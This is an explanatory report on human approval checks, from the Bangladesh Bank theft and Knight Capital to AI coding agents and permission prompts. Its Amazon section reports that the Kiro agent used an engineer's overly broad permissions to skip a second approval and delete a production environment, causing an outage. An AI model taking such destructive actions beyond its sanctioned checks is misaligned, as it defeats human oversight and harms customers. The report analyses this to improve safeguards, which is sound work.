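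Even the errors that approvers miss are mostly hidden from outsiders. Gandel and Franklin found that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money. Former regulators and risk managers told them that near misses this large were unusual at US banks. But banks don't have to report near misses, so outsiders can't compare Citigroup with its competitors. Banks could more easily measure their own approvers by recording how often a checker sends a payment back to the maker and why.

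## Bank staff who stopped fraud outside formal controls

The Citigroup trader happened to find the $444 billion mistake while checking a colleague's work. In February 2016, in one of the largest known bank thefts, hackers tried to steal $951 million from the central bank of Bangladesh. They got only $81 million, partly because people at other banks also happened to notice odd details during routine work.

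### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh Bank keeps its dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. To move money, it sends payment orders over SWIFT, a messaging network for international transfers. An FBI affidavit released by the US Department of Justice links the hackers to North Korea. They apparently got into the bank's computers by emailing its staff fake job applications. They learned to send SWIFT orders that seemed to come from the bank, and did so on the evening of Thursday, February 4, as the Bangladeshi weekend began.

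According to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in a lawsuit against the Philippine bank that received most of the money, the hackers first sent 36 orders. The New York Fed rejected 35 of them because they didn't name the intermediary bank that would pass the money on. The hackers filled in the names and resent 34, apparently forgetting one. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters in 2016, count 35 orders in the first batch, but both accounts end with 35 complete orders. Five of these went through automatically.

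| Orders | Recipient | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supposed foundation in Sri Lanka | $20 million | Paid, then returned |
| 4 | Accounts under false names in the Philippines | $81 million | Paid and mostly lost |
| 30 | Various, many at the same Philippine bank | $850 million | Never paid |

The hackers misspelled "Shalika Foundation" as "Shalika Fundation" in one of the five orders that the New York Fed paid, so the typo directly saved only $20 million. Early news reports gave it more credit, and *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (Reuters, 2016) reported that it helped prevent a theft of nearly $1 billion.

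Accounts differ on who spotted the misspelled name. Bangladesh Bank credits staff at Pan Asia Banking Corporation, the recipient's bank in Sri Lanka, who also found the amount unusually large. Eastern Eye's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that Deutsche Bank, an intermediary, also queried the payment. The mistake was lucky, but someone still had to read the name and ask about it.

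Whether the other $850 million was paid depended on the New York Fed. The Philippine accounts were at a branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) on Jupiter Street in Manila. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. When staff reviewed the orders on Friday, the name made them look more closely. A person familiar with the matter told Das and Spicer that it was a "total fluke" that the New York Fed didn't pay the full amount.

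This check was incidental, because the reviewers were looking for sanctions violations. The New York Fed's head lawyer told Congress that its procedures "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer", according to Business News BD's *Bangladesh reserve heist*.

But the staff deserve more credit than "total fluke" suggests. Das and Spicer also found that on Thursday, the day before the name Jupiter caused alarm, the staff had already questioned 12 of the unpaid orders, partly because the recipients were individuals. None of the 285 orders Bangladesh Bank had sent in the previous eight months had gone to an individual.

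It is still unclear why five orders went through and 30 did not. The four Philippine orders that the New York Fed paid also contained the word Jupiter, so the word alone can't explain the difference. We therefore can't say exactly how much of the $850 million was stopped by chance and how much by good judgement.

The same facts strongly support better software. Bangladesh Bank normally sent fewer than two orders per working day, so a simple rule could have held all 35 orders until someone reached the customer. Credit card companies already looked for unusual patterns in real time, while the New York Fed typically did so the next day.

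### Suspicion without a phone call

Noticing something odd doesn't help much if staff can't get an answer to their questions. The New York Fed sent its questions over SWIFT, the system the hackers controlled. Their malware had disabled the printer that printed Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT messages. An official in Dhaka found no printouts on Friday morning and assumed the printer had broken down again. Staff couldn't print the messages until about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday.

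They then emailed the New York Fed asking it to stop all payments, but its staff monitored that address only on weekdays. Calls and a fax also went unanswered. Das and Spicer report that the New York Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders. During the theft, the New York Fed had needed a call-back number, as a clerk does when a supplier's bank details change.

Another employee, an operations manager at RCBC, may have come close to saving most of the lost money. Bangladesh Bank alleges that on Friday evening she noticed millions of dollars arriving in accounts that had been inactive since they were opened nine months earlier. She reported it to her superiors, and RCBC put a hold on the accounts, but senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later.

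About $22.7 million had already left the accounts that afternoon. Nearly all of the remaining $58 million left on Tuesday, when the bank reopened after a holiday. If the allegation is true, keeping the hold in place would have saved almost three times as much as the typo did.

The courts have not settled the matter. A US federal court dismissed the lawsuit in March 2020, according to BusinessWorld's *United States court dismisses Bangladesh Bank case vs RCBC, Bloomberry*. The Business Standard's *Reserve heist* reports that a New York state court allowed a second suit to proceed in January 2023.

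### Training bank tellers

Tellers who serve older customers often make the same kind of incidental catch. According to *The BankSafe Journey* by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, about half of financial exploitation cases come to light because someone happened to see or hear something before the money left the account. To make detection less dependent on chance, AARP developed BankSafe, an online course that teaches bank and credit union employees to recognise exploitation and act before the customer loses the money.

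Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology evaluated the course in a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 institutions in 11 states. It compared employees who took the course with a control group. The *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, Virginia Tech's summary of the results, doesn't explain how branches were assigned to the two groups. If the keenest branches volunteered for the training, their staff might have stopped more fraud even without it.

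The totals come from The League Insider's *AARP develops training to prevent financial elder abuse* and AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), and the amounts per employee come from McKnight's Senior Living. Dividing each group's total by its amount per employee gives the group's approximate size.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved in six months | $900,915 | $54,384 |
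| Money saved per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Employees, by division | about 1,040 | about 780 |

Trained employees therefore saved about 12 times as much each. However, Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* says the results include one customer who avoided losing $500,000. If that customer dealt with a trained employee, as seems likely, the trained group saved only about $385 per employee without that case, or five and a half times the untrained figure. If an untrained teller had stopped one fraud of that size, the untrained group would have saved about $710 per employee, almost as much as the trained group did with the case included.

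The number of reports is better evidence because it depends less on one large case. Trained employees reported suspected exploitation at about four times the rate of the others. But some of those suspicions may have been wrong, and employees who are told to report will probably report more even if they notice nothing new.

The training still looks worthwhile, since even $385 in six months pays for many hours of a teller's time. AARP's estimate that trained employees have prevented the theft of nearly $300 million since 2019 adds little to this evidence, because AARP bases such estimates on the same study and on self-reported account data.

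In six months, about 780 untrained employees together saved less than half of the $120,000 that AARP says the average victim loses. Either untrained tellers rarely stop this kind of fraud, or they rarely report stopping it.

### Calling the police from the branch

The industry association UK Finance, local police forces and National Trading Standards run the UK's Banking Protocol. It trains staff at banks, building societies, credit unions and post offices to recognise customers who may be victims of fraud and to call the police while the customer is still there. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, from 12,034 emergency calls that led to 136 arrests. Since it began, the scheme has led to more than 81,000 calls and 1,662 arrests, and UK Finance puts the total prevented at £433 million.

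In one case from April 2025, two customers had paid £16,000 for gutter work to a roofing company that had cold-called them and given them no contract. They came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in a van and arrested them on suspicion of fraud.

UK Finance doesn't explain alongside its totals how it estimates prevented losses. The obvious method is to count what the customer was about to pay, which would be £15,000 here. That method overstates the benefit if the customer would have changed their mind anyway, or pays the same fraudster from a phone a week later. It understates the benefit if the fraudster would have kept coming back, as these roofers already had. The 2025 total works out at about £4,900 per call, but a call only shows that someone suspected fraud.

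An online payment form would have asked for the roofers' name and account number and the amount, and all three could have been correct. The roofers had already taken money from these customers through a card machine. At the counter, an employee can see when customers are frightened or confused and ask what the money is for. Such questions seem natural because the customers need the employee's help anyway. The conversation also gives the customers time to reconsider and the police time to arrive.

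Tellers also miss fraud. A fraudster can tell a customer to say the money is for a new kitchen, and a customer who trusts the fraudster may say it convincingly. Many victims never visit a branch. In 2025 the UK had 248,070 cases of people being tricked into paying, about 20 times the number of Banking Protocol calls. Two thirds of such cases begin online.

### Name matching and warnings

Online banks have replaced part of the teller's role with software. In the UK, a system called confirmation of payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if the names differ. The app may also display a general fraud warning. Customers can usually dismiss either warning and make the payment anyway.

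Name matching helps against only some kinds of fraud. Suppose a house buyer receives an email that seems to come from her solicitor but contains a fraudster's account number. When she types the solicitor's name, the bank finds a different name on the account, and its warning may save her deposit. But if she is paying a fake investment firm that she believes is real, the firm's name matches the account, and the bank in effect reassures her.

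The loss figures fit this pattern. UK Finance reports that authorised fraud, in which victims are tricked into making the payment themselves, cost £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% from 2024. Payments diverted from a genuine recipient made up about £139 million of this, or just under a quarter, down from over half in 2020. Losses from frauds in which victims intended to pay the account but didn't know it was a fraudster's, mostly for investments and purchases, rose 35% to £437 million.

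Name matching probably contributed to the shift, but customers may also have become more aware of diverted payments. The increase is partly due to delayed reporting, because victims of investment and romance fraud may take years to realise what happened.

Name matching probably wouldn't have stopped the Philippine payments in the Bangladesh theft either. According to the US Department of Justice affidavit, the orders gave the same false names used to open the accounts. The RCBC employee was suspicious because those accounts had been inactive, which name matching doesn't check.

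Losses from authorised fraud continued to grow in the first half of 2026, reaching £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Supporters of automated screening can cite the £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud that UK Finance says the industry stopped in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to steal. That is nearly 29 times what UK Finance credits to the Banking Protocol. Tellers could not examine millions of card payments a day, however many the banks employed.

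But the £1.68 billion covers only unauthorised fraud, in which a thief pays with someone else's card or account. Software can detect that the thief doesn't shop like the cardholder. In authorised fraud, the real customer logs in with the right password and wants the payment to go through, so the figure doesn't show that software can do what the employee did for the roofers' customers.

### Holding a payment

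Banks can also introduce a delay like the one at the counter. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives them time to phone the customer and ask the questions a teller would ask.

Because fraud is rare, holding suspicious payments can delay many honest ones for each fraud stopped. Open Banking, a UK industry body, puts the fraud rate at about one in 2,500 payments in 2025. In a hypothetical example, a bank handles a million payments, 400 of them fraudulent, and holds the most suspicious 1%. If that 1% includes half the frauds, the bank stops 200 frauds and delays 9,800 honest payments, or 49 for each fraud stopped.

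UK Finance's figures imply an average loss of about £315 per fraud, so this hold would save only about £6 for each honest payment it delays. That barely covers the cost of a phone call, without counting the trouble caused when someone's rent arrives late. The average authorised fraud costs about £2,300, which would raise the saving to £47. Holds therefore make most sense for large payments to new recipients, where the potential loss is much larger than the cost of a call.

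Banks also used to have little financial reason to make that call, because the customer often bore the loss while the bank risked annoying honest customers. Rules introduced in October 2024 require UK banks and payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. Seers reports for Reuters that banks returned £354.3 million to victims in 2025.

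Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found the UK's policies on authorised fraud had reduced losses in their first year. But UK Finance's total for authorised fraud rose by £92 million in 2025. Both can be true if losses would otherwise have risen faster, or if criminals moved to payments the rules don't cover.

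## Approvals before software changes: Knight Capital to Amazon

The software that screens payments changes all the time, and a mistake in one change can affect every customer at once. Companies therefore have people check software changes as well as individual payments. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician made a mistake while installing new software and nobody checked the work.

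### How a change reaches customers

Suppose the pump factory's payment software handles only dollar invoices, and a programmer at the software company wants it to accept euros too. She writes the new code on a separate copy of the program. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the main version. It shows her colleagues every line she added or deleted.

In a step programmers call peer review, one colleague reads these lines. He notices that the software compares the invoice with the purchase order before converting the currency. An invoice for €8,000 would therefore match an order for $8,000, and the factory would pay too much. She corrects the error, and he approves the change.

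Automated tests also run the program on prepared cases. One test submits a $9,500 invoice for an $8,000 pump and confirms that the software holds the payment. A company can repeat thousands of these tests after every change, but they cover only the situations somebody thought of.

Some companies also require approval from outside the team. Traditionally this comes from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a group that meets regularly to decide on proposed changes. Its members usually read a form that describes the change, its risks and the plan for undoing it, rather than the code itself.

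Finally, someone deploys the new version by installing it on the servers, the computers that run the program for customers. A cautious company deploys gradually, perhaps to 1% of customers on the first day, and watches whether errors increase. If they do, it rolls back by reinstalling the previous version. Rolling back doesn't recover money that the software has already paid out.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

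Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated the loss. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) explains how it happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part.

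The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted from the servers. The programmers also reused a flag, an on-off setting attached to each order, that had once activated Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Power Peg was also broken. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if a customer ordered 500 shares, Power Peg would buy them and keep buying.

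Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

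From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 to find out why a function they had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the position exceeded it, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large position came from.

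They then made things worse by rolling back the new code on the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC (2013) announced. This was small compared with the trading loss.

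### Would a second technician have caught it?

The SEC believes a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the loss. This is plausible, but it depends on what the second technician would have looked at. The SEC doesn't explain why the first technician missed the server. If the installation list named only seven servers, a colleague using the same list would have found nothing wrong. Citigroup's approvers similarly all relied on the same mistaken belief about one field.

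A second technician who logged in to every server and checked the installed version would almost certainly have found the problem. Software does this better, by calculating a short fingerprint of the program on each server and reporting any server whose fingerprint differs from the others. This takes seconds and can run every hour. It needs a complete list of servers, which should come from the network that sends them orders, not from the technician's notes.

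The table gives a rough judgement of what other checks would have done.

| Check | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|
| Peer review of the new code | Would not have found the missed server, but a reviewer might have objected to reusing the flag |
| Automated tests of the new code | None, because the new code worked |
| Approval by a board before installation | None, because the mistake came later |
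| Second technician using the first one's list | Uncertain |
| Second technician inspecting all eight servers | Would have found the mistake |
| Automated comparison of all eight servers | Would have found the mistake |
| A person reading the 97 emails | Would probably have led staff to the mistake before the market opened |
| An enforced limit on the account | Would have stopped the trading early |

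Knight installed the code over several days, but this gradual deployment didn't help either, because the new kind of order reached all the servers at once when the exchange's programme started on August 1. If Knight had sent these orders to one server at a time, it would have risked much less, and the faulty server would have stood out.

The simplest protection may have been to retest Power Peg in 2005, which Knight did not do when it moved the counter. A test that checked whether the function stopped after filling an order would have failed immediately. The SEC also notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have worked whatever caused the error.

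Even a slow human check would have been worth the cost. If a second technician spent an hour checking each installation at $100 an hour, the $460 million Knight lost would pay for 4.6 million checks. Few companies risk losing that much from one mistake, but many could justify an hour's check on the systems that move their money.

### Evidence on approval boards

After an accident like this, managers often start requiring someone senior to approve changes. The best-known evidence against doing so comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) used six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals.

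Survey respondents answer questions about the main application they work on, including what percentage of changes go wrong (LaunchDarkly reproduces part of this question). DORA then uses statistical clustering to sort the respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers. Low performers reported that 46% to 60% of their changes failed.

DORA found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with lower failure rates. But it found that heavy approval processes slowed delivery and led teams to release larger batches less often, which was associated with more failures. It recommends that a colleague review changes during development, alongside automated tests and monitoring. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a further finding that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

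To illustrate the batch effect, suppose each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A team that releases changes one at a time will have a failure in 1% of its releases. If it has to wait for a board that meets fortnightly and releases 100 changes together, the chance of at least one failure in that release is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The team still has about one bad change in every hundred, but it now has to find that change among 99 others while customers wait.

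This also shows a weakness in the evidence. If respondents count each release as one change, slow teams will report higher failure rates even if their boards do no harm to the code. The 2.6 figure has a similar problem. DORA counts speed as part of performance, so a process that makes people wait for approval will tend to put them among the low performers.

The data are also self-reported. The same person estimates the failures and describes the approval process, and an engineer who is fed up with the company may answer both questions too negatively. Few people know offhand what share of their changes failed last year. Boards are probably also more common at banks and other companies with old, fragile systems, and some companies set one up because they had too many failures. A survey can't easily separate these explanations from the effect of the board.

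The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators that fined Citigroup, had better data in one respect, because it reviewed about a million actual changes at financial firms. According to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site on software systems, the regulator found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases also had higher success rates, according to another page on the site, which fits DORA's finding.

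A board that approves every change may still reduce risk. Engineers may prepare changes more carefully because they know the board will ask about them, and they may withdraw the worst ones before the meeting. The wiki's conclusion that such a board isn't filtering out risk therefore goes a little too far. But this benefit is hard to measure and the review certainly causes delay, so a board that hasn't rejected anything in a year should at least be able to name some changes that its questions improved.

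Forrester's *The New Change Management* uses a separate survey and reaches a more moderate conclusion. Sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or failure rates, but effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with availability in the study. People are likely to call their process effective if their systems stay up, which may explain part of that correlation. Still, the two findings suggest that the problem is sending every change to a board, including harmless ones.

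### A colleague and a board

A colleague who works on the same program can ask why a change reuses an old flag and whether any code still responds to it. An approval board would have seen only a form, on which Knight's team might have written that the router code supported the exchange's new programme, that they had tested it, and that they would reinstall the old version if anything went wrong. All of that could have been true, and the board would probably have approved it, including the reinstallation that later made the losses worse.

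An SEC rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's trading controls complied with the rule. In March 2012 he signed a document certifying only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the wording was wrong. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and the controls themselves were inadequate. None of the nine signatures led anyone to check what the router could do.

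Boards are more useful for spotting risks that a colleague reviewing the code may not know about. For example, two teams may plan changes to connected systems for the same night, or a team may want to replace the payment system in the week of a large sale. DORA recommends that boards keep coordinating teams and settling business trade-offs, and leave the detailed review to people who know the code.

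Peer review also provides segregation of duties, which matters for settings such as the factory's tolerance for overcharges. DORA's surveys measure speed and failures, but don't show which kind of approval prevents fraud. Two friends on a small team may approve each other's changes without reading them, or collude. A second reviewer from another team therefore seems reasonable for changes to payment rules or access rights, though it would be wasteful for a change to a button's colour.

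### Amazon's missing second approval

In December 2025, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, that the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, was responsible. According to The Verge's summary of the report, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

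Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push a change. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than they should have been, so it did not need the second approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries. It also said the newspaper's claim of a second incident at AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before each action by default, although users can configure this, and such prompts can also fail.

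Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's both involve an engineer with too much access and an approval step that didn't apply. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a working system to make a change to it, and might have asked a colleague first. An overly broad permission that has never caused harm can quickly become dangerous when an agent uses it.

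Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. These safeguards are consistent with the claim of user error, since a second person is useful mainly because users make errors, though The Decoder argues that adding them afterwards is hard to reconcile with that claim. The Stack makes the better criticism that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. Someone with the right job title but little knowledge of the service might have approved the deletion without asking why Kiro needed it, a question that a colleague who knew the service could have raised.

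The approval rule has to apply to the engineer's account as well as to Kiro. If Kiro needs two approvals but the account needs none, an agent using that account can bypass the rule. AWS could prevent this by making the server reject any deletion that lacks a second person's approval, whether a person or an agent requests it.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. In one of them, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*. Amazon attributed that outage to a software deployment.

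Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's technology, called staff to a meeting about the incidents. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that his briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. CNBC obtained documents in which he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. An early version of the meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting.

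Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false and says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

The note and the denial are hard to reconcile. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon never put into practice, or the company may not count a rule for one group as a new requirement. Outsiders can't tell whether the rule changed anything.

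In the wiki incident, the engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. As reported, the rule left unclear whether such a change would count as AI-assisted if the engineer typed it without further help. Engineers who wanted to avoid a delay could easily decide that it didn't. A senior engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date might have caught the mistake, whether or not the engineer had used AI to find the page.

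The rule would also have covered a very large number of changes. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, from the Financial Times, reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If a senior engineer supervised eight people who each made five AI-assisted changes a day, reading all 40 at 15 minutes each would take ten hours. The engineer would soon start approving most of them unread, as the SBA's team leads did with batches of loans.

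Treadwell's other idea, extra friction for the most critical systems, makes more sense. A change that could stop every customer from checking out deserves a senior engineer's review, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Most changes can't do that, so senior engineers would have time to read the ones that could.

Later statements from Amazon's technical leaders don't make clear what happened to the reviews. In June, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer, argued that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" because people are inconsistent, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. In July, Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer, told Fortune that AI tools make it more important to be able to review code. These views are compatible if reviewers concentrate on fewer changes.

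*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published in October, puts AI at the centre of software engineering. It warns that counts of code changes and reviews are "deeply flawed" as measures and could do harm as targets. This warning is sensible for approval rules too, because counting completed reviews rewards their number rather than their quality. Amazon hasn't published figures on outages before and after the peer review it introduced at AWS, so there is no public evidence on whether it worked.

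### Reviewing code that AI writes

DORA's more recent surveys cover many companies, not only Amazon. Google (2025) published the results of one that ran from June 13 to July 21, 2025, and described AI as amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to InfoQ (2026), respondents who used AI more reported greater personal effectiveness and better code, but also less stable software delivery.

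Software can become less stable even as its code improves. Each function may be better written than before, while changes become larger and reviewers have less time for them. InfoQ also mentions that more code can overwhelm manual reviews. The number of outages can rise even if the failure rate falls. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 300 and its failure rate drops from 5% to 3%, it goes from five failures a month to nine.

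The survey can't confirm any of these explanations. Its roughly 5,000 respondents again described their own work, and the effects were modest. DORA's research lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement". In a later report on the return on investment from AI coding, DORA (2026) warns that more code without proper oversight increases the work of checking it. The report takes the link with instability from the 2025 survey, so it doesn't add a second measurement. AI coding tools have also improved a lot since mid-2025, and both the benefits and the failures may be different now.

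More recent figures come from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports these answers:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer have risen by at least 25% since adopting AI tools | 50% |
| The organisation relies on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
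| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-written changes as well as human-written ones | 26% |
| The organisation has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code | 14% |

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and stood to gain if reviewing looked like a problem. The answers are still believable, because a report by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also describes pressure on reviews and concerns over reliability, according to Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

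Pull requests are also getting bigger. If a team opens 25% more of them and each is 25% longer, its reviewers have 56% more code to read and, working the same hours, 36% less time for each line. Neither survey shows how many more defects get through as a result. To measure that, a company would need to compare the defects that reviewers found with those that customers found later, and few seem to publish this comparison.

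Having the agent review its own code saves time and will catch some slips, especially if the review starts without the history of how the agent wrote the code. But it isn't an independent check. If the agent wrote the factory's payment software to treat every invoice as being in dollars, it may well miss that mistake when it reviews the software. Anthropic's AI shop supervisor similarly shared blind spots with the shopkeeper it was supervising. A different model may help, but it will miss the same mistake if both work from a description that never mentions euros.

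Some engineers want to stop relying on people to read every line of code. On SE Radio (2026), Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at AWS, described an approach in which people write a detailed specification of what the software must do, AI writes code to fit it, and automated tests check the result. Some of these tests generate many random inputs and check that a stated rule holds every time. For the factory, one rule could be that the software never pays more than 2% above the order price. For Knight, it could have been that the router never trades more shares than the customer ordered.

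This would probably have caught Power Peg's fault, and it handles growing amounts of code far better than a tired reviewer. People still need to check the specification, because a program can follow every rule in it and still pay a fraudster if nobody wrote a rule about changed bank details. But a page of rules is much easier to read carefully than 5,000 lines of code.

Careful reading of code has limits too. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes an outage at Microsoft in November 2026. In July, the company had released a fix containing a bug that made servers stop responding under a particular kind of load. The bug stayed on servers around the world for more than three months before it caused the outage. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it.

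Woodruff worries that failures like this happened even under the old process of human review and testing, which companies are now weakening. The example also suggests that the old process didn't stop this kind of bug. A reviewer can rarely tell from the code how thousands of servers will behave under an unusual load, and a gradual rollout in July wouldn't have helped if that load didn't occur until November. Companies need a way to detect such a failure and undo it quickly, whoever wrote or approved the change.

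For most AI-written changes, then, automated tests and gradual deployment can do more than a hurried reviewer. People's time is better spent reviewing the few changes that can delete data, move money or alter who has access. If those make up 5% of 300 changes a month, the team has 15 to review. At an hour each, that takes about two working days a month, which most teams can manage.

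## Permission prompts for AI agents

A coding agent can delete data while it is working, before anyone has reviewed its code. Developers therefore added permission prompts, which make the agent stop, show the user its next action, and wait for approval. A busy user may face hundreds of these prompts a day.

### What the user sees

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make the pump factory's payment software accept euros. The agent reads the program without asking. Before it changes a file, a prompt shows the proposed change, and before it runs the automated tests, another shows the command. The programmer can approve, refuse, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

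The prompt shows the command but not always its effect. A command to delete a folder looks much the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of last year's invoices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on earlier research on phone permissions and security warnings to argue that a prompt doesn't ensure that people understand the request or think about its consequences.

Users can also change how often the agent asks. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the main settings, and a keystroke switches between them during a session:

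| Setting | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves commands and file changes |
| Accept edits | File changes go ahead, and the user approves most other actions |
| Plan | The agent proposes a plan, which the user approves or rejects |
| Auto | Software checks risky actions in place of the user |
| Bypass | Almost everything goes ahead unchecked |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox determines which files Codex can change and whether it can reach the internet. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, it prompts the user, who can approve that action once or approve all actions of that type for the session.

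### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Many users had also stopped seeing most prompts. About half of command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of sessions started with the prompts switched off.

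Anthropic takes the 97% acceptance rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to establish this, but such approval fatigue is plausible, and it probably affected the Citigroup trader too.

The useful measure of a reviewer is the catch rate, the share of bad requests they refuse, rather than the share of all requests they accept. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and accepts 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also accepts 97%, but on average catches only about one of the bad ones. If only five requests are bad, the perfect reviewer accepts 99.5% and looks even more careless. Measuring the catch rate requires seeded errors, which here means putting known dangerous requests among the ordinary ones.

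Users are less likely to approve when Claude presents a whole plan, and they reject 39% of plans. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may just want something different, but people evidently read the plans. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which a programmer can judge more easily than the 40th command in a series.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action go ahead automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work the agent does before it stops), and experienced users in about 9%.

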